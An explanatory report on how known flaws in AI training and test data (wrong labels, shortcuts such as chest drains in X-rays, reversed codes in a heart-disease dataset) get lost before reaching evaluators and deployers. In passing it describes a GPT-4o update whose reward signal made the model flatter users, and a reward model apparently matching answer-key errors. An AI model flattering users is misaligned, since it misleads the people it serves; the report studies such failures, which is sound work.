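# Getting known data flaws to the people who evaluate and deploy AI models

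## Known data flaws and the people who need to hear of them

Developers train an AI model on one set of data and test it on another, and both sets have flaws. The people who collected or labelled the data often know these flaws at first hand, such as which items have the wrong answer, which hospital supplied most of the images, or which group of people hardly appears. The people who evaluate or deploy the model may never hear about them. How this knowledge is passed on, and where it gets lost, is a practical problem in AI safety, because a test result means little to someone who does not know what is wrong with the data behind it.

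### How a model learns from data, and who handles it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. In the simplest arrangement, each example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, such as the word "pneumonia". During training, software runs the model on an input, compares the output with the label and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the error. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, uses the term "target labels" rather than the more common "ground truth" because labels come from human annotators or automatic rules and may not match reality. The survey also distinguishes between defining a task in words and defining it by the pairs in the dataset. A model learns from the pairs, so if they fit the description badly, it may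 do well on the data but badly at the task.

Large general-purpose models go through more stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, describes them. Developers and data workers first gather, clean and filter the data. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples then produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine that model by training it on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning, which scores outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward signal, may come from human raters, from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict what raters prefer. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and someone deploys it.

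Developers test a model on a set of examples with known answers, which they hold back from training. A benchmark is a test set that many groups use to compare their models.

Three groups matter here. The data team, which includes contracted annotators and the builders of training environments, collects, labels, filters and maintains the data. An evaluator is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who tests a model to inform a decision about it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use. One company can fill two of these roles. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines firms that sell training data to developers and also run private leaderboards on which models compete, using Scale AI as the example. Data flaws should be easier to communicate to evaluators inside such a firm, but the firm also has a reason to think well of its own data.

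### What counts as a flaw

A data flaw is a property of a model's training or test data, or of its reward signal, that makes the model worse or its test results misleading for some use. Whether a property is a flaw depends on the use. X-rays of small children are good data for a model of childhood pneumonia but poor for one that will examine adults. A flaw is known if at least one person who made, labelled, audited or used the data has identified it.

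The simplest data flaw is a label error, where the recorded answer is wrong. Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten standard test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites this figure and a later estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, are faulty. The rate can be higher in individual sets. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents sorted by type, reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages.

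A label artifact is a pattern left by the labelling process that lets a model predict the label without doing the task. Suppose annotators have to write a sentence that contradicts a given one. Many will reach for "not" or "nobody", and a model can then guess "contradiction" from the negation alone, without reading the first sentence. Researchers check for this by hiding part of the input. Paullada and colleagues cite several language datasets on which models still did well when the part they supposedly needed was missing. The RVL-CDIP audit used a similar check on identification codes printed on the pages. With the codes removed, every model that had trained on the collection lost accuracy, while models that had never trained on it became 0.3 to 1.8 points more accurate. (The labellers did not write those codes, so this is a cousin of the label artifact, but the shortcut is the same.)

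Collection bias is a systematic difference between the cases collected and the cases the model will meet. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest images or predict its course. Of the 61 papers it examines in detail, 16 took their comparison cases from a pneumonia dataset made up entirely of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model trained on that mixture can score very well by telling children from adults. The review also cites an experiment in which a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from even with the lungs blanked out, scoring between 0.92 and nearly 1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

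The same X-rays illustrate the proxy label, which records something easy to measure instead of what is wanted, as when a hospital's model predicts the cost of care instead of illness. SayedElahl, Farouk and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis*, report 96.71% accuracy in detecting COVID-19. Their images are 5,856 X-rays of children, taken before the pandemic and labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". The researchers use the word "proxy" themselves, and justify the choice by saying that viral pneumonia looks similar on an X-ray. Even if it does, no image in the set shows a patient with COVID-19, so the accuracy figure cannot measure how well the model detects it.

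Leakage means that the training data contains test items. Roberts and colleagues found a paper that claimed to test its model on outside data, but the outside dataset contained both of the sets used for training. Wrong labels can help reveal leakage. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compared how often reward models agree with benchmark answers that are probably wrong. One model agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. A model that reproduces the mistakes in an answer key may well have trained on the key, although tuning too closely to the benchmark could produce the same pattern.

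The last kind of flaw is a reward signal that scores the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more from GPT-5.1 onwards. Staff eventually found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers given without the personality, and creature words turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. The goblins did little harm, but a more harmful habit could spread in the same way.

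### Reported, unreported and unnoticed

The pneumonia X-rays are of young children, a known flaw for anyone who studies adults. By 2020, *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* had described the same 5,856 images as coming from children aged one to five in Guangzhou, but Roberts and colleagues found that papers using the images commonly failed to mention the children's ages.

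Other flaws are known but not reported. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors for Scale AI filled a project meant to improve Google's AI with gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models. Scale's internal documents described the problem, and the public learned of it because the business magazine Inc. obtained them, as Futurism recounts. Google's own staff may or may not have known. This matters because a vendor and its client can both know about a flaw without an outside evaluator hearing of it.

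Some flaws remain unknown even though anyone could work them out from public records. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives an example that comes close. XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hostile online speech from four countries, has documentation that the audit calls exemplary. Yet the annotators' agreement on the Kenyan slice (a slice is a subset of cases that share a property and are scored separately) was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The documentation describes the collection as a whole, so a reader who wants to know how reliable the Kenyan labels are has to look beyond it.

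The remedy depends on why the information is missing. A better form won't make a vendor disclose what it has a motive to hide, and a duty to disclose doesn't help when nobody has calculated the number.

### The six steps

Medicine has a long-standing version of this problem. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe the path from research to patient as a "leaky pipe" with seven steps, from the doctor's awareness of a finding to the patient's keeping to the treatment. Some of the flow escapes at each, which helps explain why doctors routinely follow no more than a third of guideline recommendations on average. A known data flaw has six steps to pass:

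1. Recorded: someone who has noticed the flaw writes it down.
2. Attached: the note sits with the data, where a person who obtains the data will find it.
3. Carried: the note survives when others copy, rename, filter or merge the data.
4. Delivered: the note reaches the evaluator of a model that depends on the data.
5. Read and understood: the evaluator sees what the flaw means for the test at hand.
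6. Acted on: someone adds a test, discounts a score, repairs the data or restricts how people use the model.

Failures are easy to find at every step. *VIDS* (2026), a proposed standard for medical imaging data, scored four well-known datasets on provenance, the record of where data came from and who made it. The average was 0.4 out of 5. Two of the datasets had no documentation of label quality. For the other two, a diligent reader could calculate the agreement between annotators from the raw files or look it up in a published paper, but the dataset itself did not include it, so that information passed the first step but failed the second.

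Copying a dataset also copies its flaws, but may leave out the warnings about them. Many researchers got the children's X-rays through Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, and a number of papers refer to them by the wrong name, which makes the original description harder to find. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections that people assemble from older ones and pass on under a new name. Benchmarks have the same problem. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, their makers freeze the labels at release, and later benchmarks copy them, mistakes included.

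Whether people hear of a data flaw depends on what developers choose to disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers' openness about training data is limited and inconsistent, sometimes for legitimate reasons of trade secrecy. Readers can also miss a disclosed flaw if they read only part of a paper. SayedElahl and colleagues state the children's ages plainly in their description of the data, but their abstract uses the phrase "COVID-19 chest X-rays", and many people read only abstracts.

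A warning can reach the people who decide whether to release a model without changing their decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers over good ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before release. The company launched it anyway because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good, and began to withdraw it three days later. The case fits the sixth step imperfectly because the testers had an impression rather than a diagnosis, but the people who made the decision had received their warning.

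### Why small losses add up

If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that a known flaw leads to action is the product of the six separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

As an illustration, if each of the six steps works 80% of the time, P is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 90% it is about 53%. For four flaws in five to get through, each step would have to work about 96% of the time. Perfecting one step while the other five stay at 80% raises P only to about 33%. If five steps work 95% of the time and one works 30% of the time, P is about 23%, which is lower than if all six worked 80% of the time.

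In practice the steps are not independent, because organisations that are careful at one step tend to be careful at the others. The formula still holds if each figure is the success rate among flaws that passed all the earlier steps, but multiplying overall averages gives the wrong result. Suppose half of all flaws arise where every step works 95% of the time, and half where every step works 65% of the time. The average step still works 80% of the time, yet about 41% of flaws now lead to action, most of them in the careful half. Dependence can also lower the share of flaws that lead to action. A data team is most likely to write down a flaw that would spoil a headline result, but its employer may be least keen to pass that flaw on. Warnings are also lost in batches, because a merge that drops the documentation drops every warning in it.

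The rates probably also vary with the kind of flaw, as they do with the kind of advice in medicine. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines* cites evidence that advice on drugs is lost after doctors have adopted it, while advice on medical management is lost after they hear of it but before they agree with it.

An evaluator can sometimes find a flaw without being told about it, but this takes a lot of work. The label review of RVL-CDIP took seven annotators about two years. Automatic error detection on the same test pages caught only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the detector learns from the labels it is checking and so learns consistent mistakes as if they were correct. Asking the people who already know about the flaw takes far less work, provided their answer reaches the evaluator.

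The next two sections cover how an unreported flaw affects an evaluation and where knowledge of flaws gets lost. The sections after them follow the steps in order. They discuss datasheets under recording and attaching, lineage tools and copied datasets under carrying, and corrections of test sets and developers' disclosures under delivery. Under the last two steps, understanding and action, they discuss the tests an evaluator can build from a reported flaw and the deployers who never heard of one. The final section covers what the evidence supports.

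## How an unreported flaw distorts an evaluation

A test score measures how often a model's outputs agree with the recorded labels on the cases the data team collected. If the cases or the labels are flawed, so is the score, and the evaluator usually can't tell from the number alone. Many flaws raise the score, and when a flaw lowers it, the evaluator is likely to blame the model.

Several of the results below use a measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a model gives every patient a number, higher for those more likely to have a disease. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher number than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to give sick patients lower numbers than healthy ones. The AUC depends on which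 sick patients are in the test, but not on how many of the patients are sick.

### When training and test data share the flaw

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on the patient's X-rays. Many models that detect pneumothorax have been trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients that researchers released with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software extracted its labels from radiologists' written reports. The labels cover 14 conditions but do not record whether the patient already had a drain.

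Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a copy of CheXNet, a widely used model trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then marked each collapsed lung in the test set as drained or undrained. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on the drained cases and 0.77 on the undrained ones. It therefore did worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill, than on treated ones, which are usually harmless.

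The overall figure closely matched the one that CheXNet's developers had published. An evaluator who reran the standard test would have seen only a successful replication. Holding images back from training shows whether a model has merely memorised its examples, but it does not protect against a pattern that runs through the whole collection. Drains were associated with collapsed lungs in both the training and test images. A proxy label causes the same problem. If both sets use cost in place of illness, for example, the test measures how well the model predicts cost.

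The published figures are not quite consistent. If the drained and undrained cases share the same comparison images, the overall AUC is the average of the two separate AUCs, weighted by how common each kind of case is. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues count drains in 80% of the test set's collapsed lungs, which would give 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77, or about 0.91. An overall AUC of 0.87 would fit a share nearer 60%. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found drains less often, in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women in a sample of the collection's pneumothorax cases, and note that studies disagree. The drain shortcut does not depend on the exact share, but an evaluator would need to know the share to adjust the overall score.

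A model may score higher on drained cases without looking at the drain, because doctors may put drains into the larger collapses, which are easier to see. To separate the two effects, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, recorded the size of each collapse and the presence of drains in 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. They then compared patients who had a collapsed lung and no drain with patients who had a drain and no collapsed lung. One of their prototypes, trained on the public NIH images, could not tell these two groups apart, whatever the size of the collapse. When only the patients with a collapsed lung had drains, its AUC reached 0.856. That difference is hard to explain unless the model was relying on drains.

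Rueckel and colleagues also tried a remedy. For a later prototype, annotators outlined the edge of the collapsed lung in every positive training image. The AUC on cases with one collapsed lung rose from 0.726 to 0.877, and the gap between cases with and without tubes narrowed from 0.17 to 0.06. The later prototype was also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

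Other researchers have since found the pattern in more data and newer models. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) extended the comparison to CheXpert, a second large collection, for which two data science students with no experience of medical imaging had to label the drains by hand. Cheplygina and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, published drain labels for 3,709 of the NIH collection's pneumothorax images. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, used those labels to test six models that had learned from X-rays paired with text. Five of the six did better on collapsed lungs with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The paper's abstract has all six doing so, but its results make an exception of CXR-CLIP.)

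The gap is not always so large. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of one of the six models and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap may be smaller partly because their drain group includes X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, so a drain does not reveal the diagnosis within that group. Some of the drain labels are also wrong. Another model produced the labels for X-rays without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected had a drain despite the label "no drain".

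Not knowing about the drains also misled fairness researchers. Earlier research had found that pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. One group suspected that breast shadows were the cause and ruled them out. Olesen and colleagues sorted the test images into clusters, looked for what the best and worst clusters had in common, and found drains. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Once the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. An evaluator who knew only about that difference might well have asked for more X-rays of women, which would probably not have helped.

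Evaluators still use the NIH images, but more cautiously. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the problems with the labels and the treated patients, and repeats its main result on SIIM-ACR, where a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax. This deals with wrong labels but may not deal with the drains, because Rueckel and colleagues report that the outlined SIIM images they used all came from the NIH collection.

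### When the answer key is wrong

Wrong labels in a test set do more than add noise. They take credit away from models that give the right answer and hand it to models that make the same mistake as the labeller. Let e be the share of test items with a wrong label, c the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and r the rate at which its answers match the wrong labels on the rest. Then:

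measured accuracy = (1 − e)c + er

Suppose 6% of a test's labels are wrong. Model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and matches 5% of the wrong labels, so it scores 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05, or 89.6%. Model B is right on only 93% of the correctly labelled items but matches 60% of the wrong labels, so it scores 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.60, or 91.0%, which is 1.4 points higher than Model A.

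If A is as accurate on the mislabelled items as on the others, its true accuracy is 95%. B repeats the error on 60% of the mislabelled items, so it can be right on at most 40% of them. Its true accuracy is therefore at most 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.40, or 89.8%, which is at least five points below A's, even though A scored lower in the evaluation.

In general, B overtakes A when e(r_B − r_A) is larger than (1 − e)(c_A − c_B). With 6% wrong labels, B's r must be more than 31 points higher than A's to overcome a two-point deficit in c. With 3%, it must be about 65 points higher, and A would have stayed ahead in the example. So a small share of wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two models only if they were already close, unless one of them matches the wrong labels unusually often.

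The formula also implies that a model that never repeats a labelling mistake cannot score above 1 − e, which is 94% here. A model that scores 97% on this test must have matched at least half of the wrong labels. Evaluators would treat that score as a warning if they knew e, but without it they will probably conclude that the model is excellent.

A model can have a high r without anyone intending it. Labelling errors tend to be systematic, so a model trained on labels from the same annotators or the same automatic rule learns the same mistakes. Training on the test items has a similar effect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a high scorer on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, matched probable errors 40 points more often than its peers. On a test with 6% wrong labels, a difference in r of that size raises measured accuracy by 2.4 points.

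The best-known study of the problem, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets, six of images, three of text and one of audio. Software flagged the items on which a model's prediction confidently contradicted the label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or only a sample of them in the two largest sets. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the recorded label. About half of the reviewed items were errors.

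The error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. The rate for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, was about 6%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. These are minimum figures, because the crowd workers saw only flagged items. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would put the full rate near 20%. In more than half of those cases, the recorded label was defensible but another also fit.

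Northcutt and colleagues then examined how the label errors affected model rankings. On the 1,428 ImageNet images with a clear correction, NASNet-large matched the original, wrong label 19.6% of the time and the corrected label 66.3% of the time. The much smaller ResNet-18 matched them 6.5% and 82.4% of the time. Among 34 models, NASNet-large ranked first on these images by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

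The ranking on the full test set, however, hardly changed. Images with a clear correction (leaving out the ambiguous ones) made up only 2.9% of it, so correcting them changes the gap between these two models by less than a percentage point. To simulate a noisier test, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once about 9% of the remaining images were ones that had originally been mislabelled. This is evidence about datasets noisier than ImageNet, which qualifies the word "destabilize" in the paper's title.

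The reversal also calls for caution because a ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet errors and proposed each corrected label, which workers then confirmed. ResNet-18 and one version of ResNet-50 took the top two places on the corrected labels, and some of their advantage may come from resembling the model that proposed those labels.

Frequent errors have changed the order in which models rank. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which an AI system turns a question into a database query. It reports errors in 52.8% of the items in one benchmark, BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 62.8% of the items that could be checked in another, Spider 2.0-Snow. Some were simple misunderstandings. For example, one annotator took the American school term "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten.

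Jin and colleagues then drew 100 items from the larger set behind BIRD Mini-Dev, corrected the 48 that needed it and reran 16 systems. The system in first place fell to seventh. CHESS, previously seventh, rose from 62% to 81% and tied for first, and two others dropped nine places. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two of the corrected items because it had counted duplicates, as the annotators had. Each item is worth a full percentage point, so some of the movement may be chance, and some may come from the researchers rewriting questions as well as answers. Still, when nearly half the answer key is wrong, a system can gain almost as many points by matching its errors as by answering the other items correctly.

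In other evaluations, rankings have changed less than scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to get wrong. Accepting corrected answers as well as the original ones raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. The original key had no correct answer for about half of the images that model had apparently gotten wrong. The rankings changed much less, with a correlation of 0.90 between old and new (1 would mean no change). *BenchMarker* (2026) had ten language models answer 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places in the rankings, while removing questions that had leaked or that allowed a shortcut moved none.

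An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better can therefore often tolerate a few percent of wrong labels, provided that the lead is large and neither model has been exposed to the answer key. But many decisions depend on a model's absolute score, such as whether it is accurate enough to use or still too weak to be dangerous, and for these eight points matter a great deal. Correcting the labels can even reverse a conclusion. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 22 of the models at first did 3.7 points worse on the hard images than their ordinary accuracy would predict. With the corrected labels, they did 2.1 points better than predicted.

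### When the documentation is wrong

A dataset's documentation can be wrong even when the data are sound. Four medical centres, in Cleveland, Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, collected the UCI Heart Disease data in the 1980s to study the diagnosis of coronary artery disease. The dataset is now a standard one for teaching and benchmarking. One variable codes the type of chest pain. According to the documentation, 1 means typical angina (the classic pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle), 2 atypical angina, 3 other chest pain and 4 no symptoms.

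*Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, November 2026) showed that the chest-pain codes run in the opposite order to the documented one. If the codes are read as documented, 72.9% of the Cleveland patients without symptoms had the disease, compared with 30.4% of those with typical angina. But cardiologists have long known that typical angina is the type of chest pain that most strongly predicts the disease.

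The proof for Cleveland comes from a 1986 paper by the doctors who ran the original study. Like the UCI file, it covers 303 patients, and it gives a percentage for each of the 16 combinations of pain type, sex and disease. None of these percentages matches the file under the documented codes, but 15 match if the codes are reversed, so that a stored code k means 5 − k. No whole number of patients could produce the remaining percentage. Of the 24 ways to assign the four codes to the four pain types, no other matches more than nine of the percentages.

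The 1986 paper also contains a regression that predicts disease from age, sex and pain type. When Pattabhi refitted it with the codes as stored, the coefficient for pain was +1.10 and the constant was −7.77. Reversing the codes gave −1.10 and −2.29, which are the published values.

For the other three centres, Pattabhi checked the raw records, which have separate entries for the three defining features of typical angina: pain behind the breastbone, onset with exertion and relief with rest. Of the 352 patients with code 4, which supposedly means no symptoms, 335 had all three features. Of the 23 with code 1, which supposedly means typical angina, 22 had none.

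The mistake is old and widespread. A version of the Cleveland file from March 1990 already spells out the wrong meanings in words. Statlog (Heart), another well-known dataset, consists of 270 of the Cleveland patients with the same codes. The dataset collections OpenML and PMLB repeat the wrong descriptions, as do two Kaggle copies with about 400,000 downloads between them. A third Kaggle copy, with 386,000 downloads, swaps the lowest and highest codes, reverses the column that records who has the disease, and does not explain its codes. Its 1,025 rows contain only 302 different patients.

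Pattabhi then checked how researchers had interpreted the variable. A Google Scholar search for papers that interpret models of these data returned 230 eligible records. Pattabhi selected 150 at random and could read 124. Of these, 32 stated whether a particular type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk, and 25 of the 32 were inconsistent with the corrected reading. The documentation caused the error in 22 cases, and nine of those papers gave a medical explanation for the backwards result. One of them states that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the four types". None of the 124 papers, which included a 2026 audit of leakage in the same data, identified the reversal.

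Benchmarking could not have exposed the error, because conventional models don't take the descriptions as input. A logistic regression given the reversed codes flips the sign of one coefficient and makes identical predictions. With the codes in either order, its AUC on the Cleveland data was 0.903 when the code was treated as a number and 0.911 when it was treated as four separate categories. Reversing the codes changed the AUC of models built from decision trees by at most 0.002.

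A language model does read the descriptions. Pattabhi described each Cleveland patient in words to three small open-weight models and asked whether the patient had coronary artery disease, without training them on the data first. The table gives their AUCs when the description contained only age, sex and chest pain.

| Model | Documented labels | Corrected labels | Chest pain left out |
|---|---|---|---|
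| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.789 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 0.779 | 0.626 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.673 | 0.795 | 0.638 |

The wrong labels lowered the models' scores by between 0.12 and 0.33. Qwen and Llama did worse with them than with no information about chest pain. An evaluator using the documented labels would conclude that Qwen ranks heart patients no better than chance, when in fact Qwen applies the correct meaning of angina to values that the documentation mislabels. Unlike the chest drains, which made a model look better than it was, this flaw lowers a model's score for using medical knowledge. When the models receive all 13 variables, the loss shrinks to 0.077 for Llama, 0.016 for Qwen and almost nothing for Phi.

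*Typical Angina, Reversed* is a preprint by a single author, and some of its findings are better supported than others. Anyone can check the reversal against public files and a published table, although for Cleveland the only source is the 1986 paper because the raw file is corrupted. The figure of 25 out of 32 is less certain because Pattabhi alone classified the papers, and the search required the word "asymptomatic", which probably favours papers that make a claim about that category. The language-model test was exploratory. It used small models on one centre's patients, and Pattabhi did not run the planned repeat on the Budapest data. With the short descriptions, Qwen and Phi hardly ever favoured "yes", so their AUCs reflect the ranking of very small probabilities.

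By the definitions used here, this was a data flaw but not a known one, since there is no sign that anyone had identified it before 2026. It could have been found earlier, because the 1986 paper was in print, the raw records were in the same archive as the processed files, and anyone who tabulated disease against chest pain could have seen that the data contradicted cardiology.

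## Where knowledge is lost between data teams and evaluators

Nobody seems to have noticed the reversed chest-pain codes before 2026, so there was no warning to pass on. Somebody does know about many other flaws, or would realise they exist if a colleague asked, but the evaluator still doesn't hear about them. Most of the evidence on why comes from interviews with people who collect, label and use data, and in a few cases from researchers who watched them work.

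*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) defines a "data cascade" as a series of compounding bad effects that starts with a problem in the data. Between May and July 2020, the researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who were building AI in areas where mistakes can hurt someone, such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. All but four of the interviewees had been through at least one cascade, and 24 had been through two or more.

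The most common trigger, which 29 people described, was physical conditions that the training data had not prepared the model for, such as the weather moving a traffic camera. In 23 interviews, people described developers making decisions about subjects they did not know well. In 17, they described developers and partners with conflicting incentives, and in 11, poor documentation between organisations. Not every cascade involves a lost warning, because there may be nobody who knows that the wind has moved a camera. Only the documentation cases are clearly about one party having information that another lacked, though the cases involving unfamiliar subjects and conflicting incentives also include some gaps of this kind.

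### One cascade, from missing records to disputed patrols

One of the developers, in India, had worked on a model that predicts where poachers will strike, so that patrols can go there first. The problems started in the records of past attacks. Sambasivan and colleagues count this among the cascades that start when developers know too little about the subject and trust their data without checking it.

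After the team deployed the model, patrollers said the predicted locations were wrong. The developers learned that most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data only after they worked with the patrollers. Testing the model on held-back records would not have exposed the problem, because those records had the same gaps.

The patrollers were already short of people and time. If they had followed the predictions, they might have concentrated on some areas and left others open to poachers, although the study describes this as a risk, not something that happened.

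This warning failed at the first of the six steps. The patrollers could have pointed out what the records lacked, but the developers apparently did not ask them until after the launch. Wildlife developers in the study also had to find out late where poaching usually took place, where the water sources were, and whether a person in the data was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher. Their datasets had captured none of this.

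The story is one person's recollection, without dates or a count of the missing attacks, but the order of events is typical of the cases in the study. Developers mostly called on subject experts to collect data or help work out what had gone wrong, and some cascades took two or three years to surface.

### No one has the job of passing it on

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies, for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021). In most of these organisations, one team built the model and another collected and understood the data. In seven, the product team, which built the software around the model, handed over the data and took all the questions about it, and model builders often could not speak to the data team directly. One model builder wished for a week or two with a single person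 who understood the data, saying that without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it".

Responsibility for testing was also unclear. Model builders often considered their job finished once they had measured the model's accuracy. In several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the whole system either, and some companies left that testing to a quality department that had never tested machine learning. A data team with a warning would have had trouble finding out whom to send it to.

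Nahar and colleagues interviewed no dedicated data experts, so these complaints don't include the data teams' account of the same handovers.

*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports half-hour interviews with ten people who handle data for language models at Google, where the researchers also work. One participant, who refines models, said that "we assume that the data team has fixed everything" and looks at the data only if the trained model behaves oddly. That habit misses flaws that make a model look better, such as the chest drains in the X-ray collection, because nothing seems wrong. Another participant said that various teams build parts of the training data and that nobody really reviews what they add, because nobody can. All ten judged quality by looking over examples in a spreadsheet.

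*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) suggests that bigger and more careful organisations have not solved this problem either. It reports interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, where data practices are comparatively mature. Each team looked after its own data source, model or check, but no role covered the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that all looked correct. The paper cites only two interviewees on this point, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. Still, the finding fits with what Nahar and colleagues heard five years earlier from quite different companies, and this cause has the most support of those discussed here.

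### Writing it down earns little and can cost something

"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", a study by Sambasivan and colleagues, takes its title from a remark by a healthcare developer in India. Models bring publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and few employers reward them. Clients also expected high performance without asking what it depended on. The people who collected the data had even less incentive to be careful. One community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the data's quality, and eventually lost interest. In a few projects, field workers reportedly made data up.

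Peer review may discourage researchers from disclosing flaws in the datasets they publish. For *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 creators of well-known datasets between July and September 2022, including people behind the language benchmark GLUE and the image collection LAION-5B. One creator described a perception that papers detailing their dataset's flaws get rejected more often, because reviewers copy the list of limitations into their reviews.

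But this is a perception, and the study didn't compare acceptance rates for papers with and without such a list. The sample may also lean towards people who feel strongly about the matter, because Orr and Crawford chose some of the 47 creators they contacted for their public interest in responsible dataset practices, and interviewed only those who agreed to talk. Twelve of the 18 interviewees had built their datasets at universities, so the finding is weak evidence about companies, where creators can document a flaw without going through a reviewer.

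### Annotators answer to the client

Annotators see more of the individual examples than anyone else. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on several weeks spent at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and people at companies that use labelled data.

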